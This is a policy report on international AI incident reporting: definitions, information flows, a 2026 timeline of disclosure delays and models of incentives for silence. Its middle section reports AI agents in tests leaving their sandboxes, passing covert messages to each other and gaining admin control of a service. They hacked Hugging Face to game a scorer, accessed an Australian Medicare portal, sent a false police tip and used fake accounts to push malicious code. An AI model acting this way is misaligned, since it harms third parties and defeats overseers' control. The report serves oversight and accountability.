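# International AI incident reporting: why states and companies withhold safety data, and what nuclear, aviation and pandemic rules offer

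## AI incidents and who needs to hear about them

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, or to a breach of the limits its operator set for it. A chatbot can cause one by giving someone dangerous medical advice. An agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by operating computers or other tools, can cause one by accessing a live website by mistake during a test. Incident reporting means telling an authority about a particular incident, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Airlines, nuclear operators and health ministries have done something similar for decades, with mixed results, but the practice is new for AI. The European Union and several US states have passed laws requiring incident reporting, and the US federal government has issued voluntary guidance. In September 2026 the United States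 and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to the official statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The company running the system usually learns of an incident first. Others who may need to know include rival developers whose models could have the same flaw, regulators, the people harmed, and the governments of other affected countries.

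### What counts as an incident

The usual starting point is a pair of definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws and sorted events by whether harm has actually happened. If it has, and an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to it directly or indirectly, the event is an AI incident. The harm has to fall into one of four groups:

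- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that has caused no harm but could plausibly lead to some. A near miss, which could have become an incident but did not, therefore counts as a hazard.

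The four groups are broader than they seem. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and a company's financial or reputational loss counts as harm to property. Training a model on someone else's protected material can be an incident before anybody has used the model.

Suppose a man gets a phone call in which a scammer uses an AI clone of his daughter's voice to beg for money. He goes to his bank to make the transfer, but a suspicious employee stops it. Because no money has moved, this looks like a hazard under the OECD's definitions. If the call left the man badly shaken, however, that is arguably psychological harm, which would make it an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of such events, would list it as an incident either way, provided someone had documented it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts "near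 harm" alongside harm, and one of its examples is a voice-clone scam interrupted by a bank employee.

Under US federal guidance, the same phone call would not be a control incident, the guidance's central category, even if the man had lost his savings. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute (NIST), the signals intelligence agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency (CISA), concerns "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the limits or human oversight that its operator imposed. The scam does not meet this definition because the cloning software did what its user asked.

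*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a 2026 test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The model, which the AI company Anthropic was testing, instead found the live State Department site and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. This looks very much like a control incident, since the federal definition requires no outside victim, but it is much harder to find a harm of the kind the OECD describes.

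Even "near miss" has no settled meaning. Atherton and McGregor require that something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot is behaving dangerously and a worker cuts its power, the event is near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. The NIST, NSA and CISA definition drops this condition and covers any event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The choice of definition makes a large difference to AI developers. When an agent probes the edges of its test environment and the environment contains it, there is nothing to record under Atherton and McGregor's definition, because the environment is a built-in safeguard.

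The designers of a reporting system have to choose such boundaries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven choices they face, including how far a risk must have materialised, who reports to whom, and whether reporters may stay anonymous. Perset and Aranda deliberately leave each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to cover and what makes an incident serious. That flexibility probably helped governments agree on the wording, but it also means that counts from two countries may not measure the same thing. A company with a duty to report has to tell the authority only about what the local definition covers.

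Deployment data record who uses a released AI system, for what, and how it fails. An incident report describes one event, but deployment data cover the system's ordinary use, so they can be used to calculate how often incidents happen. Forty reports of a coding agent deleting files indicate a far higher failure rate if the agent ran a thousand times that month than if it ran ten million times. Deployment data can also reveal problems that build slowly. Perset and Aranda point out that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and someone who sees one complaint at a time is unlikely to notice.

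### Sharing, reporting, notification and response

People often use several terms interchangeably for sharing and acting on information about AI incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three terms in its title. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, added "notification" to mean a voluntary warning between governments. They chose it over "reporting", which was close in meaning but sounded to them like regulation.

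| Term | When | Between whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously, whether or not anything has gone wrong | Developers, researchers, governments and civil society, in all directions | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an event that meets set criteria, usually within a deadline | From a company to an authority | Awareness and oversight |
| Incident notification | Promptly after a particular event | From one government to another | Warning |
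| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | The developer's own teams, with outside help where needed | Containment and repair |

One event can lead to all four. Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and copies itself onto servers in another country. The developer's security team shuts it down (response) and files an account with its regulator (reporting). The regulator's government warns the government of the other country (notification). Some weeks later, the developer describes the flaw to its competitors so that they can look for it in their own systems (sharing).

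The distinctions matter because the four activities fail for different reasons. Sharing depends on trust, and the Frontier Model Forum expects participants to stop sharing quickly if they fear that what they say will lead to a penalty or lawsuit, or help a competitor. Reporting is usually a legal obligation, and it fails when the law is vague about what must be reported, because each company interprets the rule differently and the authority receives reports it cannot compare. An authority may also have a good reporting system but nobody able to act on the reports.

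The Frontier Model Forum would also generally leave near misses to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad mandatory triggers bury the important reports and discourage companies from passing on early warnings. The argument has some merit, but the position deserves more suspicion because one would expect it from an association of the companies that would have to file the reports. Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance think tank whose work Hoefer cites, recommend extending reporting regimes to near misses.

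### The routes information can take

When a company reports an AI incident to its own government, the sender is normally the developer and the receiver is a regulator or security agency, such as the European Commission's AI Office or the three American agencies behind the federal guidance. With a single report, an agency can check that the developer has contained the problem and warn anyone else who is exposed. A large collection of reports is more useful because it can show which control failures recur and which safeguards catch them. Hoefer argues that it could also help officials tell a new class of failure from one that ordinary cybersecurity can already handle.

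A company that learns of an incident at another company can often act at once. A technique that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's, and a rival that hears of it can test its own model the same day. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that a developer might also revise its safety thresholds after learning of a new capability or risk elsewhere, or use the information to prepare an emergency plan. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security.

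People affected by an AI incident need to hear about it from the company involved so they can limit the damage. For example, a firm that learns an AI agent has entered its server can change its passwords and look for anything the agent left behind. Publishing the information also reaches people the company would never think to contact, such as outside researchers who can design tests around real behaviour, insurers trying to work out which precautions reduce risk, and courts that must decide whether a failure was foreseeable.

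American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60% of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks involving their products or users. The comparison covers only what companies publish, so a Chinese developer that reported such risks only to its ministry would be counted as not disclosing them.

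**From one government to another.** A ministry or agency warns its counterpart abroad, which can then alert its own companies and infrastructure operators and search its networks for the same problem. The warning can also keep the counterpart from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, a danger that Karson and Koh stress between the United States and China. They are concerned with events such as a compromised AI system attacking critical infrastructure in several countries at once, so they count something as an incident only if it endangers life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The voice-clone scam and the visa applications would fall well short of that threshold.

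IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes routine exchanges before such warnings and joint reviews after them. The channel that the two governments agreed on in September still lacks detail. In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

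If a developer tells its own government nothing, that government usually has nothing to share abroad. Karson and Koh concede that domestic reporting remains underdeveloped in both countries. They would build the channel anyway, because setting one up takes time and waiting for domestic reporting to mature could take too long.

### Who knows what

Each party to an AI incident has different information about it. The developer has the model and, if it runs the system on its own servers, logs of what the system received and what it did at each step. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download and run has no such logs for other people's copies. The deployer, the person or organisation that puts the system to use, knows what it was doing and why. Victims see the harm but often don't know that AI was involved, and foreign governments often don't learn of the incident until someone tells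 them.

In the voice-clone case, the company behind the cloning software may have a record of the audio, the bank knows about the attempted transfer, and the man knows what he heard. Under Atherton and McGregor's definition, the deployer is the scammer, so the deployer will not report the incident.

A company may also hold the logs of an incident without having read them. In July 2026, another Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the company detected this in late September and told the department in early October. For about two months, the police had the tip without Anthropic's account of where it came from, and Anthropic had not noticed that its model had sent it. A rule that sets a reporting deadline from when the company becomes aware of an incident would not have required Anthropic to report this one in August.

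Outsiders have few ways to learn about incidents that companies don't disclose. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) judges that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that government is trying to catch up. Public monitoring relies heavily on the press. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, and the events it finds are probably only a subset of the total. If an AI agent misbehaves inside a company's test environment, the press won't report it unless the company announces it or someone leaks it.

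The parties also have not settled who should combine the information about an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants. The remaining work included collecting evidence, sharing incident information, and dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

For now, little information about AI incidents is shared, and much of what others learn depends on the developer choosing to disclose it. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure.

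## The agent breakouts of 2026 and how they became known

During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly got into other people's computer systems. Many were taking tests of hacking ability without some of their usual safeguards, and the testers had not meant them to reach outsiders' systems. The harm was mostly modest, but the people affected often heard about it weeks or months later, and some heard only because a different company had admitted to a similar incident.

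### Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed a security incident. The intruders turned out to be agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing on a set of hacking exercises. Most of what the public knows about the timing comes from the technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August.

The trouble began in May, when agents started leaving messages for one another on an internal service meant only to supply them with software. By 26 May some had used the service to get onto the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security alarm went off. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, responders found that agents had gained administrator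 control of it.

OpenAI blocked that route and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. It had told the service's maker about the security flaw on 6 July, a day after discovering the takeover. Software companies customarily warn each other about such flaws, but OpenAI had no comparable routine for alarming behaviour by its own agents. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet see the significance of the messages.

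The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not know about the break-in. On 17 July, after learning of Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Another alarm on 19 July finally led OpenAI's staff to link the company's agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, and made the connection public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

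OpenAI took eight days from the start of the breach to detect something wrong, nine to tell the victim, Hugging Face, and ten to tell the public. Once it understood what had happened, it went public quickly, within about a day. The blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, gives the company some credit for this but points out that Hugging Face had by then reported the hack to the authorities. Silence would have been risky because Hugging Face was already investigating and had an OpenAI server name in its evidence, so the episode is weak evidence of what OpenAI does when nobody else knows.

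The earlier warnings took much longer to become public. The agents' conduct in May and June would probably fit the US federal definition of a control incident, since they had already got past limits on their access. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, 71 days after agents had used the service to get online. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Sabin (2026) says more bluntly in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

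### What the outside investigators could look at

On 29 July OpenAI also agreed to an outside investigation by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises, for which the investigators took no payment.

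They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as set, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool the automated scorer.

The investigation sought to answer seven agreed questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any attempt at concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The official window ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data came from 7 July onwards.

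A good deal lay outside the agreement:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security breach went
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair
- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. In exchange, the investigators could state whether it had redacted anything important. They wrote that it had not, except where they marked a gap. One of those gaps concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The investigators could not question that model, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it themselves.

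These limits were probably less serious for the seven questions than they sound. OpenAI first supplied about 285 selected transcripts, then added nearly 1,200 that it had picked with a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators tried to trace 100 random messages to their authors and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. But they had too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

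This is far more information about the agents' actions than outsiders normally get. It includes almost nothing about who at OpenAI knew what, and when, because the company's handling of the incident was out of scope. The public has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the evaluation continue after the alarm of 27 June.

Leaving out the wider pattern also mattered. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system on 18 June, eight days before the window opened.

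### The email to Australia

OpenAI's agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the Australian public health insurance scheme run by the agency Services Australia. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files there. The agent also reached three other government systems.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives the fullest timeline, drawing on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's statement. OpenAI found the June activity in mid-August, during a review of old training and evaluation records that it undertook because of Hugging Face. It told Australia on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to a public Services Australia inbox. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September.

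The total delay was 84 days. If "mid-August" means the 15th, the access went unnoticed for 58 days, and OpenAI then knew about it for another 26 before telling anyone in the Australian government. During those 26 days it published its technical report on Hugging Face. Earlier in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, who said Altman did not mention the access.

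OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The original reasoning has some merit, because a hasty warning can name the wrong system or understate the damage. But after four weeks of extra investigation, the email was only five paragraphs long. It identified an affected page and a file, and explained that the agent had needed no private account or password. A security team could have used these details in August.

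Services Australia then took four days after reading the email to alert the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency, and eleven days to ask OpenAI for details. The public found out around 24 September, two weeks after the email and 98 days after the access. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that point to delays and worries in Canberra as well. Sending an intrusion warning to a general inbox makes such delays more likely. An agreed contact on each side would probably have prevented most of the delay in September, but none of the delay in August.

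Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the hack unacceptable. He described it in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He complained that it took “way too long” (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

OpenAI apologised. It had already promised several times to improve its disclosures. On 4 August it promised clearer notification processes for tests run by outside partners. Its technical report of 26 August, published while it was still withholding the Medicare finding, included a plan to settle who decides when to notify affected parties. In early September, after another case that it had not disclosed, it promised a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct by a model that departs from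 what its developer intended.

### Cases that outsiders exposed

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the public wiki's edit history, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stayed quiet about it for weeks.

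One reason may be how OpenAI first classified these events. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company initially saw the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as one result of models adopting misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Security teams know to notify the victim of a break-in. Agents writing on an abandoned wiki are harder to classify, and everyone may have assumed that another team would decide whether to notify anyone.

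Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) responded to the discovery in a letter to Altman dated 9 September. It complained of a "more sprawling and significant campaign" by the agents than OpenAI had disclosed, and of reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. OpenAI emailed Services Australia the next day, though the timing could easily be a coincidence.

Google's case also depended on outsiders. The company disclosed an episode involving its Gemini model and three companies after a newspaper asked about it.

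### Anthropic's review and the British test

Anthropic found its first cases by searching its own records for similar incidents, which it began doing two days after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had supplied the test environment. A misunderstanding between the two companies left it connected to the internet, even though the models had been told in their instructions that it was not. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

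Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and identified all three incidents by the next day. It sent notices on 27 July and reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the activity. It disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July while still trying to contact the third.

The earliest incidents dated from April, however, and about three months passed before anyone searched the existing records for them. Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

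On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website during its tests. In a post on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described a made-up target whose name happened to match a real domain. Anthropic described the same mistake in its worst case, so the two companies' models may well have attacked the same website.

Anthropic was also slow to detect the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The victims in that case, in the case of the visa applications and in Australia were public authorities, so Anthropic could not warn them without also telling a government.

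The remaining incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 25 July, AISI began a hacking evaluation with internet access deliberately enabled. Its security team spotted unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI then reviewed 122 runs and counted 19 unsanctioned actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

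According to AISI (2026), in the worst run Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations.

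AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its first account the following day, a week after detection. It admitted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. On 23 October, 80 days after the first account, it published a fuller analysis of why the model acted as it did.

### How long disclosure took

The figures in brackets are days since the event began. A dash means that the date is unclear.

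| Episode | Event | Detected | Affected party told | Government told | Public told | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (8) | 20 July (9) | Before 21 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face (5); 21 July by OpenAI (10) | Victim, then developer |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | Mid-August (about 58) | 10 September (84) | 10 September (84) | About 24 September (98) | Developer found it; Australian government made it public |
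| OpenAI and the German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | — | — | — | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | — | — | — | — | After a newspaper asked | Journalists |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July (85–114) | 27 July, two of three (88–117) | — | 30 July (91–120) | Developer |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | — | By 29 July | — | — | 4 August | Evaluator |
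| Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | Early October | — | Developer |
| Anthropic and the visa applications | 2026 | — | — | — | — | — |
| UK AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July (up to 3) | — | 28 July; AISI is a government body | 4 August (up to 10) | Evaluator |

The ranges for Anthropic's three organisations apply to the earliest incidents, which could have happened at any point in April.

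Measured from the event, at least one incident in that row took longer to reach notification than the Medicare breach did. Anthropic looks much better because it sent its notices three days after identifying the incidents, while OpenAI took nearly four weeks. Measuring from identification seems the fair way to judge a company's willingness to disclose, but a victim whose systems have been open to intruders since April may reasonably care more about the total delay.

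Supporters of voluntary disclosure can point to the last two weeks of July. Hugging Face announced its breach, OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic searched its records as a result. Anthropic then warned Irregular, which two days later warned OpenAI about another incident. OpenAI's own search after the Hugging Face breach eventually found the Medicare access. At least four victims, the three organisations and Australia, were warned because of searches prompted by somebody else's breach. One company's openness can evidently help others notice their own incidents sooner. A confidential report to a regulator might not have done this unless the regulator passed it on quickly.

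Voluntary disclosure is much harder to defend as a way to ensure that victims hear promptly. After detection, the people affected waited a day in the Hugging Face case, three days in Anthropic's and about 26 days in Australia's. In the wiki case, the public heard from outside researchers. Each company largely set its own timetable. Whether any law required a report is a separate question, though Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI mainly blames.

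The need to finish an investigation doesn't explain much of the difference either. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after making the connection and published its technical report 36 days later. AISI and Anthropic also published first accounts while they still had work to do. A short preliminary warning was clearly possible. The obvious difference between the two cases is that Hugging Face was already investigating in July, whereas only OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion in August. This comparison of two incidents at one company is suggestive at best, and OpenAI may also have thought a two-month-old intrusion less urgent.

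The known cases probably make voluntary disclosure look better than it is, because an incident that a company found and kept to itself would not appear in the table. The wiki posts would also be missing if nobody had searched the edit history of a dormant German website.

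## Why companies and governments stay silent

Ordinary incentives, as well as bad faith, could explain why OpenAI waited weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. Whoever reports an incident faces some downside, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

### A sharing game

Suppose two AI developers have each found a safety problem and must decide whether to tell the other. Sending a report lowers the sender's payoff by 3 units (c) and raises the recipient's by 5 (b). The table shows company A's payoff.

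| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 2 | −3 |
| A stays silent | 5 | 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 3 more by staying silent than by reporting. B faces the same choice, so both stay silent and get 0, even though each would have received 2 if both had reported.

Now the two companies meet repeatedly, and each shares until the other fails to, after which it never shares again. The outcome depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit in the next round. Sharing forever is worth 2/(1 − δ), while staying silent earns 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing therefore holds if δ is at least 0.6, or c/b in general.

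That looks achievable for companies that expect to deal with each other for years. It is harder for companies that expect the race to end in two years, because they put less weight on later rounds. Retaliation also requires the other company to notice that a report was withheld. If that happens only 20% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.88.

Confidentiality helps by reducing c, the loss from reporting. If it cuts c from 3 to 1, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.2 when silence is always noticed, and from 0.88 to 0.56 when silence is noticed a fifth of the time.

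A fine for silence can work even in a single round, but only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds c, the cost of reporting. If c is 3 and the chance of detection is 20%, the fine must be more than 15. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a bond instead, which developers pay in advance and get back in stages if they take part in good faith. A bond is easier to collect than a fine, but someone still has to detect when a company withholds information.

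So far, B's gain has not harmed A, but if they are rivals, it probably does. Suppose that a sender loses a fraction k of whatever the recipient gains, perhaps because the recipient catches up. Mutual sharing then gives each company (1 − k)b − c, which is positive only when c is less than (1 − k)b. With k at 0.5 and c at 3, each gets −0.5. Both do better with no sharing, so they would refuse this bargain even if a court could enforce it perfectly. If c fell to 1, each would get 1.5, but the discount factor would have to be at least 0.7 for sharing to last.

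The −0.5 counts only the effect on each company. If each report also spared the public 2 units of harm, sharing would produce a net benefit of 3, even though the companies would together lose 1. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that companies have too little reason to prevent harms that fall on others, especially harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. This supports a legal duty to report where companies would never agree to share. The fine for withholding a report would have to be large enough to deter it, and with a 20% chance of detection, it would now have to exceed 27.5.

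### What a report costs a company

**Lawsuits.** A plaintiff seeking damages has to establish a harm, and a record of AI incidents is a list of harms. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this is a large part of why companies have not contributed to shared incident databases. In American litigation each side can demand the other's relevant documents, so a jury may see an honest internal account of a failure even if the company never shared it. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand other lawsuits waiting on the result.

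Part of c therefore arises when an engineer writes the report. McGregor observes that many companies collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". He advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. That could well make a company's own products safer, but it would do little for a rival with the same flaw. A safe harbour, which protects those who report from some or all of the legal consequences, would go further. Aviation offers pilots a limited version. But a safe harbour may keep evidence out of court that an injured person needs.

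**Reputation.** In Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, 93 of the 335 pages cover risks, including safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Disclosing an incident gives a company little protection from criticism. When Anthropic admitted the false tip, the Philadelphia police criticised the company for the delay, as Hoefer recounts. The criticism was reasonable, but a company that had found such a tip and kept quiet would have received none.

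The filing also describes a serious incident at any other frontier developer as a risk to Anthropic. This shared risk weakens rivalry as a reason to stay silent. If a competitor's accident would lead to tighter regulation of the whole industry, a company that helps prevent it is partly protecting itself.

**Trade secrets.** An incident report detailed enough to be useful may have to describe the model, its tools and how the company trained it. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to leave out how OpenAI trained and used its main model. A leaked secret raises c, and it also raises k if a rival learns from it.

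**User privacy.** Incident logs from a released product contain whatever people typed into it, which could be medical questions or a client's files. Test logs can be sensitive too, as when Anthropic's model reached a real organisation's database. Somebody has to remove such material before sharing the logs, and removing too much can make the incident impossible to understand.

**Unfixed weaknesses.** Until a company repairs a safeguard, a report explaining how an agent got past it can help others do the same. Software companies have long worried about this. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two episodes involving CERT, a US government-sponsored centre that collected reports of security flaws. In one, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list. In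 the other, in January 2003, a security company cut ties with CERT, accusing it of passing the company's reports to third parties, including potential competitors.

Careful handling can reduce some of these drawbacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends anonymising reports, combining them and controlling who can read them, ideally through a dedicated organisation for the field. But anonymity offers little protection because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Readers could probably identify the company from a description of 1,200 agents passing notes through an internal software service. Lawyers may also worry that antitrust law restricts what competitors can tell each other.

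### What the economics of computer security adds

Economists studied much the same problem two decades ago, when the US government was encouraging companies to share information about hacking through industry bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. Their work is worth taking seriously here because, as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes, incentives in AI safety can be structured like those in information security.

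*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each spend money to lower their chance of a breach. If one firm shares security information, part of its spending also protects the other. When an outside body can enforce sharing at no cost, the total of security spending and expected losses falls for both firms.

Security may get better or worse, because each firm can now spend less. In one numerical example, a firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still gains, because it saves more than the extra risk costs.

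When the firms can choose how much to share, they share nothing. This result is bleaker than the simple game's because it holds even though Gordon and colleagues assume that sharing is free and that neither firm profits from the other's breaches. The cause is free-riding. If A shares more, B can rely on A's work and spend less on its own, which leaves B with less to share in return. A therefore does better by keeping its information to itself, and so does B.

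The proposed remedy is to make each firm pay for the other's actual losses, less a fixed subsidy equal to the losses it would expect if everyone shared and spent the right amount. Each firm then has a reason to care about the whole group's security. The scheme would be very hard to run for AI because the sharing body would need to know what an incident could cost each developer and how much each kind of precaution reduces the risk. There are no reliable figures for either.

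The evidence from the time is thin, but it fits the theory. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified one of the sharing centres.

Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion by including customers in their model. Two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Customers who know that the firms cooperate feel safer buying from either one, so demand grows and the firms can charge more. Sharing by one firm encourages the other to share and invest more. Larger firms and firms whose products are close substitutes gain more from sharing.

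The finding about close substitutes seems to contradict the rivalry game, where stronger competition makes sharing less attractive. The results differ because sharing helps a competitor catch up in the rivalry game, while in Gal-Or and Ghose's model it softens a price war, which is worth most to firms that would otherwise undercut each other.

Their result also depends heavily on how customers react. If sharing makes customers less willing to buy, the firms share nothing. Some sharing is also nearly built into the model, because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the first bit of sharing attracts more demand than leaks drive away. Customers can't see AI developers exchanging findings in confidence, and a public incident report may well frighten people. The hopeful result probably applies best where large buyers such as banks or hospitals ask whether a developer belongs to a sharing scheme.

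*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models the race between AI companies. In the model, a laboratory has solid evidence that its system has a dangerous capability. If it warns the public, defenders can patch their software, but a rival may conclude that the laboratory is pulling ahead and start its own next push sooner. A laboratory with a valuable lead has the most to lose from this, so it stays silent more often.

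Ding illustrates the effect with invented numbers. In this example, advanced laboratories publish 18% of such findings and less advanced ones 28%, and the rival speeds up after 61% of the warnings. Adding a confidential channel hidden from the rival cuts that 61% to 8%, even if the channel reaches fewer defenders. Reporting across the two channels rises to 31% for advanced laboratories and 33% for the others. The reduction in the chance of an accident from warnings grows from 0.02 to 0.16 percentage points.

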